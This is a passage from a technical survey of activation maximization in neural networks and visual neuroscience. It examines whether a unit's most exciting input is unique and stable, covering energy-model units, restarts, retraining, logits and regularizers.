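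### Quadratic units and the energy model

A quadratic unit responds to products of pairs of pixel values:

a(x) = xᵀAx, with ‖x‖ = 1,

where A is a symmetric matrix. Such a matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂, …, which are directions that it stretches without turning. Each has an eigenvalue, the factor by which the matrix stretches it, and we can number them so that μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …. If we write x as a mixture c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, the squared weights add up to 1 and

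a(x) = μ₁c₁² + μ₂c₂² + …

The activation is therefore a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it can't exceed μ₁. It equals μ₁ only if all the weight is on eigenvectors with eigenvalue μ₁. Those eigenvectors span the top eigenspace, so the maximizers are the unit vectors in that space.

Suppose there are two pixels and the eigenvalues are 3 and 1. An input at angle θ to v₁ gives an activation of 1 + 2cos²θ, which reaches its maximum of 3 at 0 and 180 degrees. The two maximizers are therefore v₁ and −v₁, an image and its negative. If both eigenvalues are 3, every input on the circle is a maximizer because each gives an activation of 3.

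The second case resembles a real type of neuron. Complex cells in the primary visual cortex respond to stripes of a certain orientation and width, almost regardless of phase, meaning where the light and dark stripes fall. Rajan and Bialek (2012), in *Maximally informative "stimulus energies" in the analysis of neural responses to natural signals*, describe the simplest model of such a cell. It uses two Gabor filters, which are striped patterns that fade out towards the edges. The filters are identical except that the stripes of one are shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The model squares the output of each filter and adds the results:

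a(x) = (g₁·x)² + (g₂·x)².

This *energy model* is a quadratic unit with A = g₁g₁ᵀ + g₂g₂ᵀ. If the filters are perpendicular and have length 1, the top two eigenvalues are 1 and the rest are zero. The maximizers are then cos φ g₁ + sin φ g₂ for every angle φ, which are Gabor patches of every phase. A search returns one of them. Someone who saw only that picture would wrongly conclude that the stripes have to be in that exact position, because a complex cell is defined by its insensitivity to their position.

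A small change in the filters can break an exact tie. In Rajan and Bialek's formulas, the filters are a cosine and a sine wave under the same bell-shaped envelope, and their lengths differ slightly. For a fairly typical envelope, where the wave's frequency k times the envelope's width σ equals 2, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.96 after rescaling. The only maximizers are then the cosine patch and its negative, but the sine patch still produces 96 percent of the maximum response.

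A linear term breaks the remaining tie between an image and its negative, because f·x changes sign when x does. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, give an algorithm for finding the best input of fixed norm r for units of the form ½xᵀHx + f·x + c. The best input looks like f when r is small, because the linear term dominates, and like the first eigenvector of H when r is large. The best image for a unit can therefore be different at low and high contrast.

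### What guarantees a single maximizer

There is at most one maximizer if the objective J, which is the activation minus any penalty, is strictly concave and the allowed inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Strict concavity means that J at the midpoint between two different inputs is always higher than the average of J at those inputs. If two different inputs both reached the maximum, J would be higher at their midpoint, which is impossible.

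A linear unit with a squared L2 penalty meets this condition. It's tempting to think that the penalty would do the same for any unit, since −‖x‖² is strictly concave on its own. A unit with a single pixel shows that it doesn't. Let a(x) = |x|, which a network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and consider

J(x) = |x| − (λ/2)x².

For positive x, the slope is 1 − λx, so J peaks at x = 1/λ. By symmetry, it also peaks at x = −1/λ. J equals 1/(2λ) at both peaks and zero at the blank input. Raising λ from 1 to 100 moves the maximizers from ±1 to ±0.01, but no value of λ merges them, because |x| is always larger than the quadratic penalty when x is close enough to zero, but not equal to it.

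For a smooth unit, a strong enough penalty guarantees uniqueness. If the second derivative of a is at most L in every direction, then a(x) − (λ/2)‖x‖² is strictly concave for every λ greater than L. But the guarantee may be useless, because the unique maximizer may be the blank input. For example, rounding off the kink in |x| gives a(x) = √(x² + 0.01), whose second derivative is at most 10. With λ = 5, the objective still has two maximizers, at about ±0.17. With λ = 10 or more, the only maximizer is the blank input, x = 0.

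Symmetry can prevent the most exciting input from being unique. If replacing x with −x changes neither the activation nor the penalty, the negative of any maximizer is also a maximizer. Only the blank input equals its own negative, so no other input can be the unique maximizer. Similarly, a unit might respond equally to a picture of a dog facing left and its mirror image. The L2 and total variation penalties are the same for both pictures, so they don't favor either one.

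### Unique, but only just

A unique maximizer can have a great many near-equals. Close to a smooth maximum x* in the interior of the allowed region, the activation is approximately

a(x* + d) ≈ a(x*) − ½(h₁d₁² + h₂d₂² + …),

where the dᵢ are displacements along perpendicular directions and each hᵢ is a curvature, the rate at which the slope steepens as we move away from the peak. The inputs whose activation is within ε of the maximum fill an ellipsoid, and its half-width in direction i is

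√(2ε/hᵢ).

With ε = 0.5, a curvature of 100 gives a half-width of 0.1, and a curvature of 0.01 gives a half-width of 10. The maximizer is unique in both directions, but in the second we can change the input 100 times as much for the same loss of activation. The approximation may break down well before a distance of 10, so a half-width that large mainly shows that the peak is very flat. If the maximizer lies on the boundary of the allowed region, as it often does, this analysis applies to movements along the boundary.

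For a quadratic unit, the curvature depends on the gaps between eigenvalues. If we start at v₁ and turn towards vᵢ by an angle t, keeping the norm at 1, the activation falls by exactly (μ₁ − μᵢ)sin²t. Berkes and Wiskott trained quadratic units on sequences of small image patches, made by sliding, rotating and zooming a window over natural photographs. Most of the units came to resemble complex cells. In one of them, the top three eigenvalues were 6.56, 6.54 and 4.72, and the first two eigenvectors were Gabor patches a quarter of a cycle apart. When they turned the best input 90 degrees in the direction that shifts the phase, the unit kept 99.6 percent of its maximum response. In another direction, which changed the orientation of the stripes, the response dropped below 80 percent at 55 degrees.

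They also point out that, strictly speaking, there is no invariance at a maximum, because the response falls in every direction unless eigenvalues tie. An ordinary input, by contrast, lies on an iso-response surface, along which the response stays constant. The claim that a cell is invariant to phase at its preferred stimulus must therefore mean that its response falls slowly as phase changes, and anyone making that claim has to say how large a fall they will accept.

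### Several preferred inputs in image classifiers

A classifier's output for "grocery store" should respond to rows of produce and to a shopfront seen from the car park. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, called such units multifaceted and tried to make a separate picture of each facet. They sorted the roughly 1,300 training images of a class into ten clusters by the activations they produced in a late layer. Then they averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and started a search from that blurry average instead of from noise. The grocery store output yielded pictures of produce, a shopfront and a scene with a cashier. The bell pepper output yielded red, yellow and green peppers, alone and in groups. Units in the first two layers had no noticeable facets, but variety grew from the third layer on.

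Some of this variety comes from the starting images, whose colours and layout partly survive the search. A side experiment gives better evidence of separate peaks. When the researchers started from blends of two training photographs, the search often produced one facet or the other, not a mixture. Very different starting images sometimes led to similar results, though. A cut-open pepper turned into a whole one, and for one hidden unit a photocopier and a truck both turned into something like a yellow dog. The different pictures may be local maximizers of unequal height, so they don't prove that the unit has several global maximizers.

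Another approach is to run several searches at once and reward them for producing different pictures. *Feature Visualization* does this for a unit whose ordinary optimized input looks like the top of a dog's head. Some of the resulting pictures have no eyes, and one has edges that curve the other way, which suggests that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs that activate the unit broadly confirm this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. For another unit, the searches produced pictures of cats, foxes and cars. According to the paper, the reward for being different can itself add irrelevant details, such as eyes.

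Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, measured how much this diversity reduces activation. They optimized a batch of images to maximize the sum of their activations, a term for how natural the images were, and λ times the distance between the two most similar images, where λ sets the reward for diversity. If they had rewarded the average distance instead, the best solution for the energy model would have been two groups of identical images at opposite phases.

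The first test of the method used a simulated complex cell that pools several simple cells with different preferred phases. The pooling is slightly uneven, so one phase excites the cell most, but every phase evokes more than 80 percent of the maximum response. With λ = 0, four of six searches ended at the best phase. With a suitable λ, the six images were spread evenly over all phases.

Cadena and colleagues then turned to VGG-19, a version of the VGG classifier, and accepted a 10 percent loss of activation. In the layer they examined most closely, the smallest distance between images grew at least twofold for every unit, and up to a hundredfold for some. Units in an untrained copy of the network with random weights allowed much less diversity, so the invariance is mostly learned. It also depends on the architecture, since units in the early layers of ResNet-50 allowed less diversity on average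 than those of VGG-19. These increases are relative to the distance between ordinary restarts, so even a hundredfold increase can reflect only modest diversity if the restarts end at nearly the same image.

The number of alternatives a search finds depends on how much loss of activation it accepts and how it measures the difference between images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) searched for images that differed as much as possible from a unit's optimized input but kept its activation close to the original level. The search produced ten such images for each of 77 class outputs of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Activation fell by 34 percent on average, so few of these images would have passed the 10 percent test. When the search measured difference in pixels, the new images varied mainly in brightness and contrast. They varied in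 texture when it used the activations of middle layers, and in pose when it used those of late layers.

### Several preferred inputs in living neurons

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, recorded neurons while mice looked at 5,100 photographs, then trained networks overnight to predict each neuron's response. They used the networks to find the most exciting image for a neuron and 20 "varied exciting inputs". The pixels of these 20 images differed as much as possible from one image to another, but each image's predicted response had to be at least 85 percent of that for the most exciting image. The next day, the researchers showed the mice the images and recorded the same neurons.

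Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied inputs drew on average 75 percent of the response to the most exciting image, less than the predicted 85 percent. A control experiment shows that closeness to the most exciting image alone does not explain these strong responses. The researchers changed that image in random directions, keeping the results closer to it than any of the varied inputs. These images drew only 55 percent of the response to the varied inputs, and natural image patches that were also closer drew 63 percent. The region of strong response is therefore long in some directions and narrow in others, like the ellipsoid with half-widths of 10 and 0.1.

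The long directions had an unexpected structure in many neurons. One part of the neuron's receptive field (the area of the image that affects it) had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other part could contain almost any patch cut from a particular texture. Ding and colleagues call this *bipartite invariance*. To test it, they built images this way, which drew 86 percent of the response to the original varied inputs. Images that filled the whole receptive field with patches of texture drew only 31 percent. The researchers mostly tested neurons whose varied inputs were especially diverse, but a random sample of well-predicted neurons gave consistent results. A single most exciting image contains one patch of the texture and doesn't show which part of the image could have been different.

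In the retina, even the direction of the first step can depend on where a search starts. Goldin, Lefebvre and colleagues (2022, *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina*) flashed photographs at mouse and axolotl retinas, adding a different faint checkerboard each time. For each cell and photograph, they averaged the checkerboards, weighting each by the number of spikes it evoked. This average estimates the gradient at that photograph, the small change that would raise the cell's firing most. In about 14 percent of mouse cells and 17 percent of axolotl cells, the change reversed between photographs, so that brightening the receptive field raised firing for one photograph and darkening it raised firing for another.

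A single linear filter followed by an increasing function can't produce this reversal, because its gradient always points the same way. Goldin and colleagues traced the reversal to cells that combine an ON pathway, which responds to brightening, with an OFF pathway, which responds to darkening. When they blocked the ON pathway with a drug, only 4 percent of the cases in which brightening had raised firing remained. These cells resemble the unit |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where gradient ascent increases x from a positive start and decreases it from a negative one. The reversal doesn't prove that a cell has two peaks, since gradients also point in opposite directions on the two sides of a single peak. Two peaks are more plausible here because the cells respond to both brightening and darkening, and their responses reliably encode contrast.

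### Matching a whole layer

Feature inversion matches a whole layer of activations instead of one number, but many images can still produce a match. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues used this kind of search in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023) to test whether people recognize the images that a network treats as equivalent. They started from white noise and called the resulting images *model metamers*, after the physically different lights that look the same colour to people. They accepted a metamer only if its activations matched those of the original image far better than the activations of random pairs of natural images matched each other, on three measures. The network also had to put the metamer and the original image in the same class.

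People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten image networks tested, people were less accurate the later the matched stage was, and they were close to guessing for the latest stages. Many of these late-stage metamers looked like noise, though the networks recognized them as accurately as the original photographs. People's accuracy declined in the same way for metamers from two networks trained to recognize spoken words.

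In a feedforward network, each layer depends only on the one before, so two inputs that match exactly at one layer also match at every later layer. If x* maximizes a unit and another input matches it exactly throughout an earlier layer, that input drives the unit just as strongly. If it also meets the constraints and has the same penalty, it is a maximizer too, even if one image shows a recognizable object and the other looks like noise. Feather and colleagues matched natural images, not optimized inputs, and their matches were close but not exact, so their experiment supports this argument for near-maximizers but doesn't demonstrate exact ties.

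### When random restarts agree

The usual argument for uniqueness is that searches from different random images often reach the same result. Erhan and colleagues found this for most of the nine searches they ran per unit, and Nguyen and colleagues report in their survey that it often happens with later methods too. If a unit had many equally exciting inputs, random starts would probably find more than one.

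However, restarts aren't independent tests, because they share an optimizer, a regularizer and a distribution of starting images. For the unit |x| with an L2 penalty, if every start is positive, every search ends at 1/λ and none finds the equally good input at −1/λ. *Feature Visualization* explains that changing the optimizer by rescaling the gradient, for instance to slow down changes in fine detail, doesn't move the peaks but can change which peak a search reaches from a given start.

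Even with a good range of starts, agreement among a few searches is weak evidence that there is only one peak. If other peaks together attract a fraction q of the starts, the chance that n searches all miss them is (1 − q)ⁿ. If nine searches all agree, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that other peaks attract no more than about 28 percent of starts. It would take 299 searches to have a 95 percent chance of finding a peak that attracts 1 percent of starts.

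Restarts can also find the true maximizer and still give a misleading picture of the unit. Suppose we run gradient ascent on the version of the energy model with eigenvalues of 1 and 0.96, using a step size of 0.1 and rescaling the input to length 1 after every step. Each step multiplies the ratio of the sine patch to the cosine patch by (1 + 0.2 × 0.96)/(1 + 0.2), or about 0.993. A search that starts with equal amounts of both is still 27 degrees from the cosine patch after 100 steps, but less than 0.1 degrees away after 1,000. Restarts would therefore end at a range of phases if we stopped early and at the same phase, up to sign, if we waited, even though the unit responds almost equally to every phase. In the simulation by Cadena and colleagues, the four searches out of six that agreed also found the maximizer but were misleading about the unit in the same way.

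Disagreement between searches is also hard to interpret. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes six searches that began from the same noise image with identical settings but produced somewhat different pictures, and it presents this variation as a useful way to explore what a unit has learned. The differences might come from a flat peak, but they might also come from rounding errors or from searches that stopped before converging.

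A more demanding test is to deliberately search for different images that also excite the neuron strongly. For some mouse neurons, Ding and colleagues obtained 20 nearly identical images, even though their search rewarded differences and allowed the predicted response to drop by up to 15 percent. This is better evidence of near-uniqueness than getting similar images from 20 ordinary restarts, though failing to find an alternative doesn't prove that none exists.

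## Does a small change in the unit or the procedure change the picture?

Hadamard's third condition, stability, concerns small changes in the data, which here means the unit and the settings of the search. Any of the following can change:

- the weights, for example when someone retrains the network from a different random seed
- the objective, including the penalty and the choice between a class's logit and its probability
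- the starting image
- the optimizer's settings, such as the step size and the number of steps
- the precision of the arithmetic.

Changing the weights or the objective can move the maximizer. The other changes don't move it, but they can affect which input the search returns.

### The maximum is stable, but its location may not be

Suppose retraining turns a unit's activation a(x) into b(x), and the two differ by at most δ at every allowed input. The maximum activation then changes by at most δ. If x* maximizes a, then b(x*) is at least a(x*) − δ, so the new maximum is at most δ below the old one. Swapping a and b shows that it is also at most δ above.

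The location of the maximum has no such guarantee. Suppose a unit has two peaks, one of height 1.00 at a picture of a dog's face and one of height 0.99 at a picture of the front of a car. If retraining lowers the first peak by 0.02 and leaves the second unchanged, the maximizer jumps from the dog to the car, while the maximum falls only from 1.00 to 0.99. This doesn't depend on the distance between the pictures, so they can be as different as the constraints allow.

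The dog's face still gives an activation of 0.98, close to the new maximum. An old maximizer always stays within 2δ of the new maximum, so it remains a good stimulus even when it is no longer the best. A distribution that gives weight to both pictures would change much less than the single best picture does.

If the activation at the maximizer is more than 2δ higher than at every input outside its neighbourhood, a change of at most δ can't move the maximizer out of that neighbourhood. In the example, the dog's activation is higher by 0.01, so the maximizer stays near the dog under any change smaller than 0.005. But δ has to bound the change at every allowed input, and two networks with nearly the same activations on photographs may have very different activations on the images a search passes through.

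A local search can miss the jump. Gradient ascent that starts near the dog's face ends there both before and after retraining, because it doesn't compare the two peaks. The result does jump if researchers run many searches and keep the picture with the highest activation.

### Conditions that keep the maximizer in place

In its simplest form, Berge's maximum theorem applies when the set of allowed inputs is fixed, closed and bounded, and the activation varies continuously with both the input and the weights. The maximum activation then varies continuously with the weights, and after a small enough change in the weights, every new maximizer is close to some old one.

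To prove the second part, take a sequence of changes to the weights that shrink to zero, and pick a maximizer for each. Because the allowed set is closed and bounded, a subsequence of these maximizers converges to an input in the set. By continuity, the original unit responds to that input at least as strongly as to any other in the set, so the input is one of the original maximizers.

A small enough change therefore can't make a unique maximizer jump. In the example, the jump happens when the dog's peak has fallen by exactly 0.01. Both pictures are then maximizers, and lowering the peak any further eliminates the dog. Under the theorem, a small change can eliminate maximizers in this way, but it can't create new ones far from all the old ones. The theorem doesn't specify how small the change has to be.

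Strong concavity does give a figure. An objective J is strongly concave with constant μ if it curves downwards at least as sharply as −(μ/2)‖x‖² in every direction. It then has a single maximizer x*, and

J(x) ≤ J(x*) − (μ/2)‖x − x*‖².

Suppose a change alters J by at most δ everywhere and moves the maximizer to y. By the earlier argument in reverse, J(y) is within 2δ of J(x*). It follows that (μ/2)‖y − x*‖² ≤ 2δ, and so

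‖y − x*‖ ≤ 2√(δ/μ).

With μ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the maximizer moves by at most 0.2. Making δ 100 times smaller reduces this bound only to 0.02, because it scales with the square root of δ. The bound is this loose because a small change can still be steep, like the ripple in Clason's example of differentiation. If the change also alters the gradient by at most g, and the input is unconstrained, the maximizer moves by at most g/μ. A linear unit with the penalty λ‖x‖² reaches this bound. Its maximizer is w/(2λ), so changing the filter by e moves it by ‖e‖/(2λ).

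An L2 penalty strong enough to guarantee a unique maximizer for a smooth unit also guarantees stability, but again the maximizer may be the blank input. Near a single smooth peak, we can apply the first bound to each direction separately, using the curvature in that direction as μ. For δ = 0.0001, the maximizer can move by up to 0.002 in a direction with curvature 100 and by up to 0.2 in one with curvature 0.01, so the flat directions are also the unstable ones.

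For quadratic units, stability depends on the gap between the top eigenvalues. Let A be a diagonal matrix with entries μ₁ and μ₂, and add a small number ε to both off-diagonal entries. An input of norm 1 at angle θ to the old maximizer now has the activation

(μ₁ + μ₂)/2 + ½(μ₁ − μ₂) cos 2θ + ε sin 2θ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives tan 2θ = 2ε/(μ₁ − μ₂). With ε = 0.01, the outcome depends heavily on the gap:

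| Eigenvalues before | Gap | Maximizer turns by | Maximum rises from 1 to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.99 | 0.01 | 32 degrees | 1.006 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 degree | 1.0002 |

The unit from Berkes and Wiskott with top eigenvalues of 6.56, 6.54 and 4.72 has a narrow gap between the first two and a wide gap between the second and third. If we ignore its linear term, an ε of 0.01 between the first two eigenvectors would turn the best input by 22.5 degrees, but the same ε between the first and third would turn it by only 0.3 degrees. Because the first two eigenvectors differ mainly in phase, the larger turn would just shift the stripes by a sixteenth of a cycle.

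### Logits or probabilities

Maximizing a class's logit can produce a very different picture from maximizing its probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), an early paper on visualizing classes, used logits because a search can raise a class's probability just by suppressing the other classes.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes dogs from cats by the amount of fur in an image, f, and how dog-like the snout is, s. Let the dog logit be 3f + s and the cat logit 3f − s, and limit the input to f² + s² = 1. The dog logit is highest at f = 0.95 and s = 0.32, which is mostly fur. The probability of "dog" depends only on the difference between the logits, 2s, so it is highest at f = 0 and s = 1, which is all snout. Fur raises the dog score but doesn't help separate dogs from cats, because it raises the cat score equally. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues give a real example of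 shared features. A search that maximizes the output for "hartebeest", an antelope, is likely to excite the "impala" output strongly too, because the two animals look alike.

Maximizing the logarithm of the probability is a third option. The logarithm is an increasing function, so it has the same maximizers as the probability itself, but the search behaves differently. If zⱼ is the logit of class j and pⱼ its probability, the two gradients for class i are

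∇pᵢ = pᵢ(∇zᵢ − Σ pⱼ∇zⱼ) and ∇log pᵢ = ∇zᵢ − Σ pⱼ∇zⱼ.

At a starting image where each of 1,000 classes has a probability of 0.001, the gradient of a class's probability is 1,000 times smaller than the gradient of its log probability. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that early attempts to maximize probabilities may have produced poor pictures because the optimization was ill-conditioned, not because the objective included other classes.

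Logits also have a weakness, because a term added to every logit can change their maximizers without changing any probability. In the example, removing the term 3f from both logits turns the maximizer of the dog logit by 72 degrees, from mostly fur to all snout. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) used this fact to distort heatmaps, which are meant to mark the parts of an image that matter for a class. It calculated an amount from one corner of the network's last pooling layer and added it to every logit. Heatmaps based on logits then highlighted the upper left corner of the image, while those based on probabilities didn't change.

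The paper tested only heatmaps, but activation maximization follows gradients of the same logits. Classifiers usually learn from a loss that depends only on the probabilities, so the training labels don't determine the term shared by all the logits. Two training runs could therefore produce classifiers that give the same probabilities for every input, but whose logits are maximized by different inputs.

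### Restarts and rounding errors

Some experiments keep the unit and the objective fixed and vary only the search. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applied activation maximization to a network that predicts human brain activity measured by fMRI at about 20,000 points on the cortex. The unit was the average predicted activity of a brain region. The objective was that average minus the average over the rest of the cortex and minus a mild penalty on the image's spectral energy. Bladon and Bent optimized greyscale images for seven regions, with five random starts per region and 3,000 steps per search.

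The general kind of picture stayed the same across restarts, but the details varied. All five pictures for the fusiform face area, which responds to faces, contained features such as eyes, noses or jaw outlines, in different arrangements. The five for the middle temporal area, which responds to motion, showed radial or diagonal streaks. The pictures for the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes, were the most alike, showing parallel straight lines. But Bladon and Bent were least comfortable interpreting these, because the lines didn't look recognizably like scenes or buildings.

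Even searches with identical random seeds diverged. Bladon and Bent attribute this to half-precision arithmetic on the graphics card. The card may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and so round them differently and produce slightly different gradients. For example, half-precision numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart. Adding 0.0004 to 1 twice gives 1, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two 0.0004s together first and then adding 1 gives about 1.001.

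Gradient ascent with small steps shrinks such differences near a smooth peak, because both searches climb to the same point, but enlarges them in the valley between two peaks. A difference of 0.001 that grows by 1 percent per step reaches 1 after about 700 steps.

The maximum can tell us little about what the picture looks like. In the brain study, greyscale and colour searches for the face area reached almost the same predicted activity, 0.339 and 0.343, but the colour image had a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture over the face, which Bladon and Bent interpret as an adversarial pattern. For comparison, a photograph of a face scored 0.080.

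They also found that the picture with the highest activation wasn't reliably the clearest face, and they recommend choosing representative pictures by eye. This makes the pictures easier to read, but it favours those that match what the researcher expects. In their published grid, they replaced one of the five face pictures with the clearest face their method had ever produced, which makes the method look somewhat better than five ordinary restarts would. They themselves judged how similar the pictures were, and left tests with independent viewers to future work.

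Activations can be much easier to reproduce than pictures. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) tested XDream, which evolves images through a generator without using gradients. Across ten sets of random starting codes, the standard deviation of the final activation was less than 10 percent of its value. This is good evidence that a new start won't produce a much weaker stimulus, but two searches could still reach similar activations with different pictures, such as a dog's face and a car. In the higher layers, however, searches that began from strongly exciting photographs reached somewhat higher activations.

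Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, compared the pictures that five seeds produced for units inside Stable Diffusion, which generates images by removing noise in many steps. One ordinary channel yielded butterfly-like shapes at one step but noise that differed from seed to seed at two others. Its activation reached 11.7, compared with the usual range of 2.5 to 3.5, so the optimization had succeeded. Sparse-autoencoder features often gave more consistent results. One yielded diagonal strokes across seeds at every step examined, and another yielded a human figure at two of three steps.

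These are selected cases, and the researchers made each starting image by amplifying the feature while the network was generating it. Without this step, all the searches used to tune the method collapsed into noise. The agreement between seeds might therefore come partly from the starting images. But for the two sparse-autoencoder features described here, amplification alone gave mostly plain images or vague strokes, so the search probably contributed much of the recognizable content.

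### Retraining the network

Networks are easiest to compare on their class outputs, because the label identifies the same unit in each. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* optimized images for the same classes in four networks. All four produced red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly". MobileNet, the smallest network, tended to repeat the object many times, while the pictures from a vision transformer were diffuse and had no clear boundaries. A viewer could recognize the same class in the pictures even though their pixels differed greatly.

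Hidden units have no labels, so the 37th channel of one network need not correspond to the 37th channel of another. Researchers have to match units before they can compare pictures, and sometimes there is no match. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds and found matches for 91.8 percent of the features when there were 512, but for only 54.5 percent when there were 32,768. Nearly half the features of the largest autoencoder therefore had no counterpart to compare pictures with.

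Repeating only the last stage of a network's training with a different random seed can also change its units. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) fine-tuned two image networks, DINO and MAE, on photographs of birds, using two seeds for each. The average similarity between the visual concepts in DINO and those in MAE was 0.80 with either seed. Between the two versions of DINO it was 0.89, so the seed changed individual concepts but not how similar the two networks were on average.

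In neuroscience, researchers often optimize images on a network that predicts a neuron's responses, and that network's random seed is another source of variation. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker, Sinz and colleagues addressed this by training four networks from different random weights on responses from mouse visual cortex and following the average of their gradients. According to the paper, averaging gives a better estimate of the gradient and reduces high-frequency noise. The researchers also blurred the image after each step and damped fine detail in the gradient. The resulting images were stable across starting images and across days.

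They then showed the images to the same mice. In one mouse, 131 of 150 neurons responded more strongly to their optimized image than to the best Gabor patch, and the difference was statistically significant for 93 of them. Only two neurons responded significantly more to the Gabor patch. Of the 150 neurons, 114 also responded more strongly to their optimized image than to the best of 5,000 natural images, which were masked to the same size and location and matched in contrast. These neurons were among the most reliable and best predicted, so other neurons might give weaker results.

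This experiment is strong evidence that the images remain effective when the unit changes from a model to the real neuron. But it tests how strongly the neuron responds to these images, not which image it responds to most, and a very different image might excite it just as much. Walker and colleagues took the agreement between images optimized from different starting points as a sign that the selected neurons had few obvious invariances, but Ding and colleagues later used varied images to reveal invariances in many mouse neurons.

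Averaging can also hide differences between networks. Suppose one network's activation is 1.00 for a picture of a dog and 0.90 for a picture of a car, while another's is 0.90 for the dog and 1.00 for the car. Each picture averages 0.95. If a third picture produces 0.96 in both networks, it has the highest ensemble average, although it isn't the best picture for either network. It may well be the safest choice for an experiment, but it doesn't show that the networks share a best stimulus. Testing that requires a separate search on each network.

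Turishcheva, Burg and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility of predictive networks for mouse visual cortex*, compared individual networks, but not their freely optimized images. They fitted each type of model from three seeds and found that predicted responses were similar across fits, with average correlations between 0.76 and 0.86 depending on the type. They then identified the best Gabor patch for each neuron in each model and varied it to measure properties such as sensitivity to orientation and phase.

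These properties agreed much less well. Their errors ranged from 0.50 to 1.26 on Turishcheva and colleagues' scale, where 1 means that two fits of a neuron differ about as much as a neuron typically differs from the population average. One type of model tied for the highest correlation between predicted responses, 0.86, but had the largest error for three of the four properties. Good agreement on responses doesn't guarantee agreement on what a neuron is tuned to. Changing the training procedure can help, though. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) reports a method that made the grouping of neurons more consistent across seeds while preserving the models' predictive performance.

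### Stable pixels and stable concepts

An image's pixels can change greatly without changing how a viewer describes it. Shifting the stripes of a Gabor patch by half a cycle swaps light and dark. For patches of norm 1, the distance between the two images is 2, the largest possible, yet most people would describe both as stripes at the same angle. In their work on multifaceted units, Nguyen and colleagues also started searches from photographs. The resulting image sometimes showed the same facet as the photograph but with the main subject redrawn, and in two cases it contained more than one ostrich.

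Different claims need different kinds of stability:

| Claim | What has to be stable |
|---|---|
| This image excites the unit strongly | The activation, including in a retrained network or a real neuron if the claim extends to them |
| This unit responds to faces | The concept, across restarts and reasonable settings |
| This unit needs a dark stripe at this position | The position of the stripe, across restarts and small changes to the unit |
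| Training on this task produces face units | The concept, across training seeds |

Stability is necessary for the last three claims but not sufficient. For example, a stripe may appear in the same position every time because the search always finds the same one of many phases that activate the unit almost equally. To show that the unit needs the stripe there, one also has to move it and measure how far the activation falls. A stable concept may also fail to explain the unit's response to photographs, since *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) found that a network processed optimized and natural images differently through most of its layers.

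Vague concepts are easier to keep stable. One ordinary channel in the study by Szokalski and Modrzejewski produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur. The label "animal parts" covers all of these pictures, while "dog's nose" covers only some. But the broader label is less useful for predicting which animal photographs will excite the channel most. Anyone who reports a stable concept should therefore fix the list of possible labels before looking at the pictures.

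A blind matching test requires no labels. For the brain study, viewers could see one picture from each of the seven regions and try to match a new picture to its region. Random guesses would be right one time in seven. Viewers might do well on the parallel lines of the place area even if they couldn't name what the lines show. They would probably confuse the first two visual areas, whose pictures Bladon and Bent could not always tell apart.

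The same test can help when researchers compare training methods. Punjabi and Katsaggelos attributed the simple shapes in their four-class network to its easier task. To support such a claim, researchers can train several networks on each task and check whether viewers can tell from new pictures which task a network learned. If they can't, the difference between any two pictures may reflect only the training seeds.

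## How do hand-written regularizers decide what the picture shows?

A picture may stay the same across restarts and retraining partly because every search used the same regularizer. Many regularizers are short, hand-written rules, such as a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. Each rule amounts to an assumption about images, and for simple units we can calculate what it adds to the picture.

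### A penalty is a prior

Suppose a search maximizes a(x) − λR(x), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The exponential function is increasing, so the same input also maximizes

exp(a(x) − λR(x)) = exp(a(x)) · exp(−λR(x)).

If we scale the factor exp(−λR(x)) so that it sums to one over all inputs, it becomes a prior p(x). The product is then this prior reweighted towards inputs that excite the unit, and the maximizer is its most probable input, or MAP estimate. A hard limit is also a prior, uniform over the allowed inputs and zero elsewhere. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes its own regularizers as "simple, hand-coded p(x) models".

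The interpretation is exact when a(x) is the logarithm of a class's probability, because by Bayes' rule the product is then proportional to the probability of the image given the class. A hidden neuron's activation isn't the logarithm of any probability, and its scale is arbitrary. In a ReLU network, we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the network's output. The neuron's activation is then 10 times larger, so a penalty with the same λ has a tenth of its former influence.

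Some penalties don't define a proper distribution. Total variation ignores overall brightness, so exp(−λTV(x)) adds up to infinity unless something else limits the pixels.

### One unit, four pictures

Consider a linear unit with three inputs and weights w = (3, −1, 2). We measure each input from its average, so zero is mid-grey. Under four common assumptions, the best input is:

| Assumption | Best input | Activation |
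|---|---|---|
| L2 ball: squares add up to at most 1 | (0.80, −0.27, 0.53) | 3.74 |
| Box: each input between −1 and 1 | (1, −1, 1) | 6 |
| L1 ball: absolute values add up to at most 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 |
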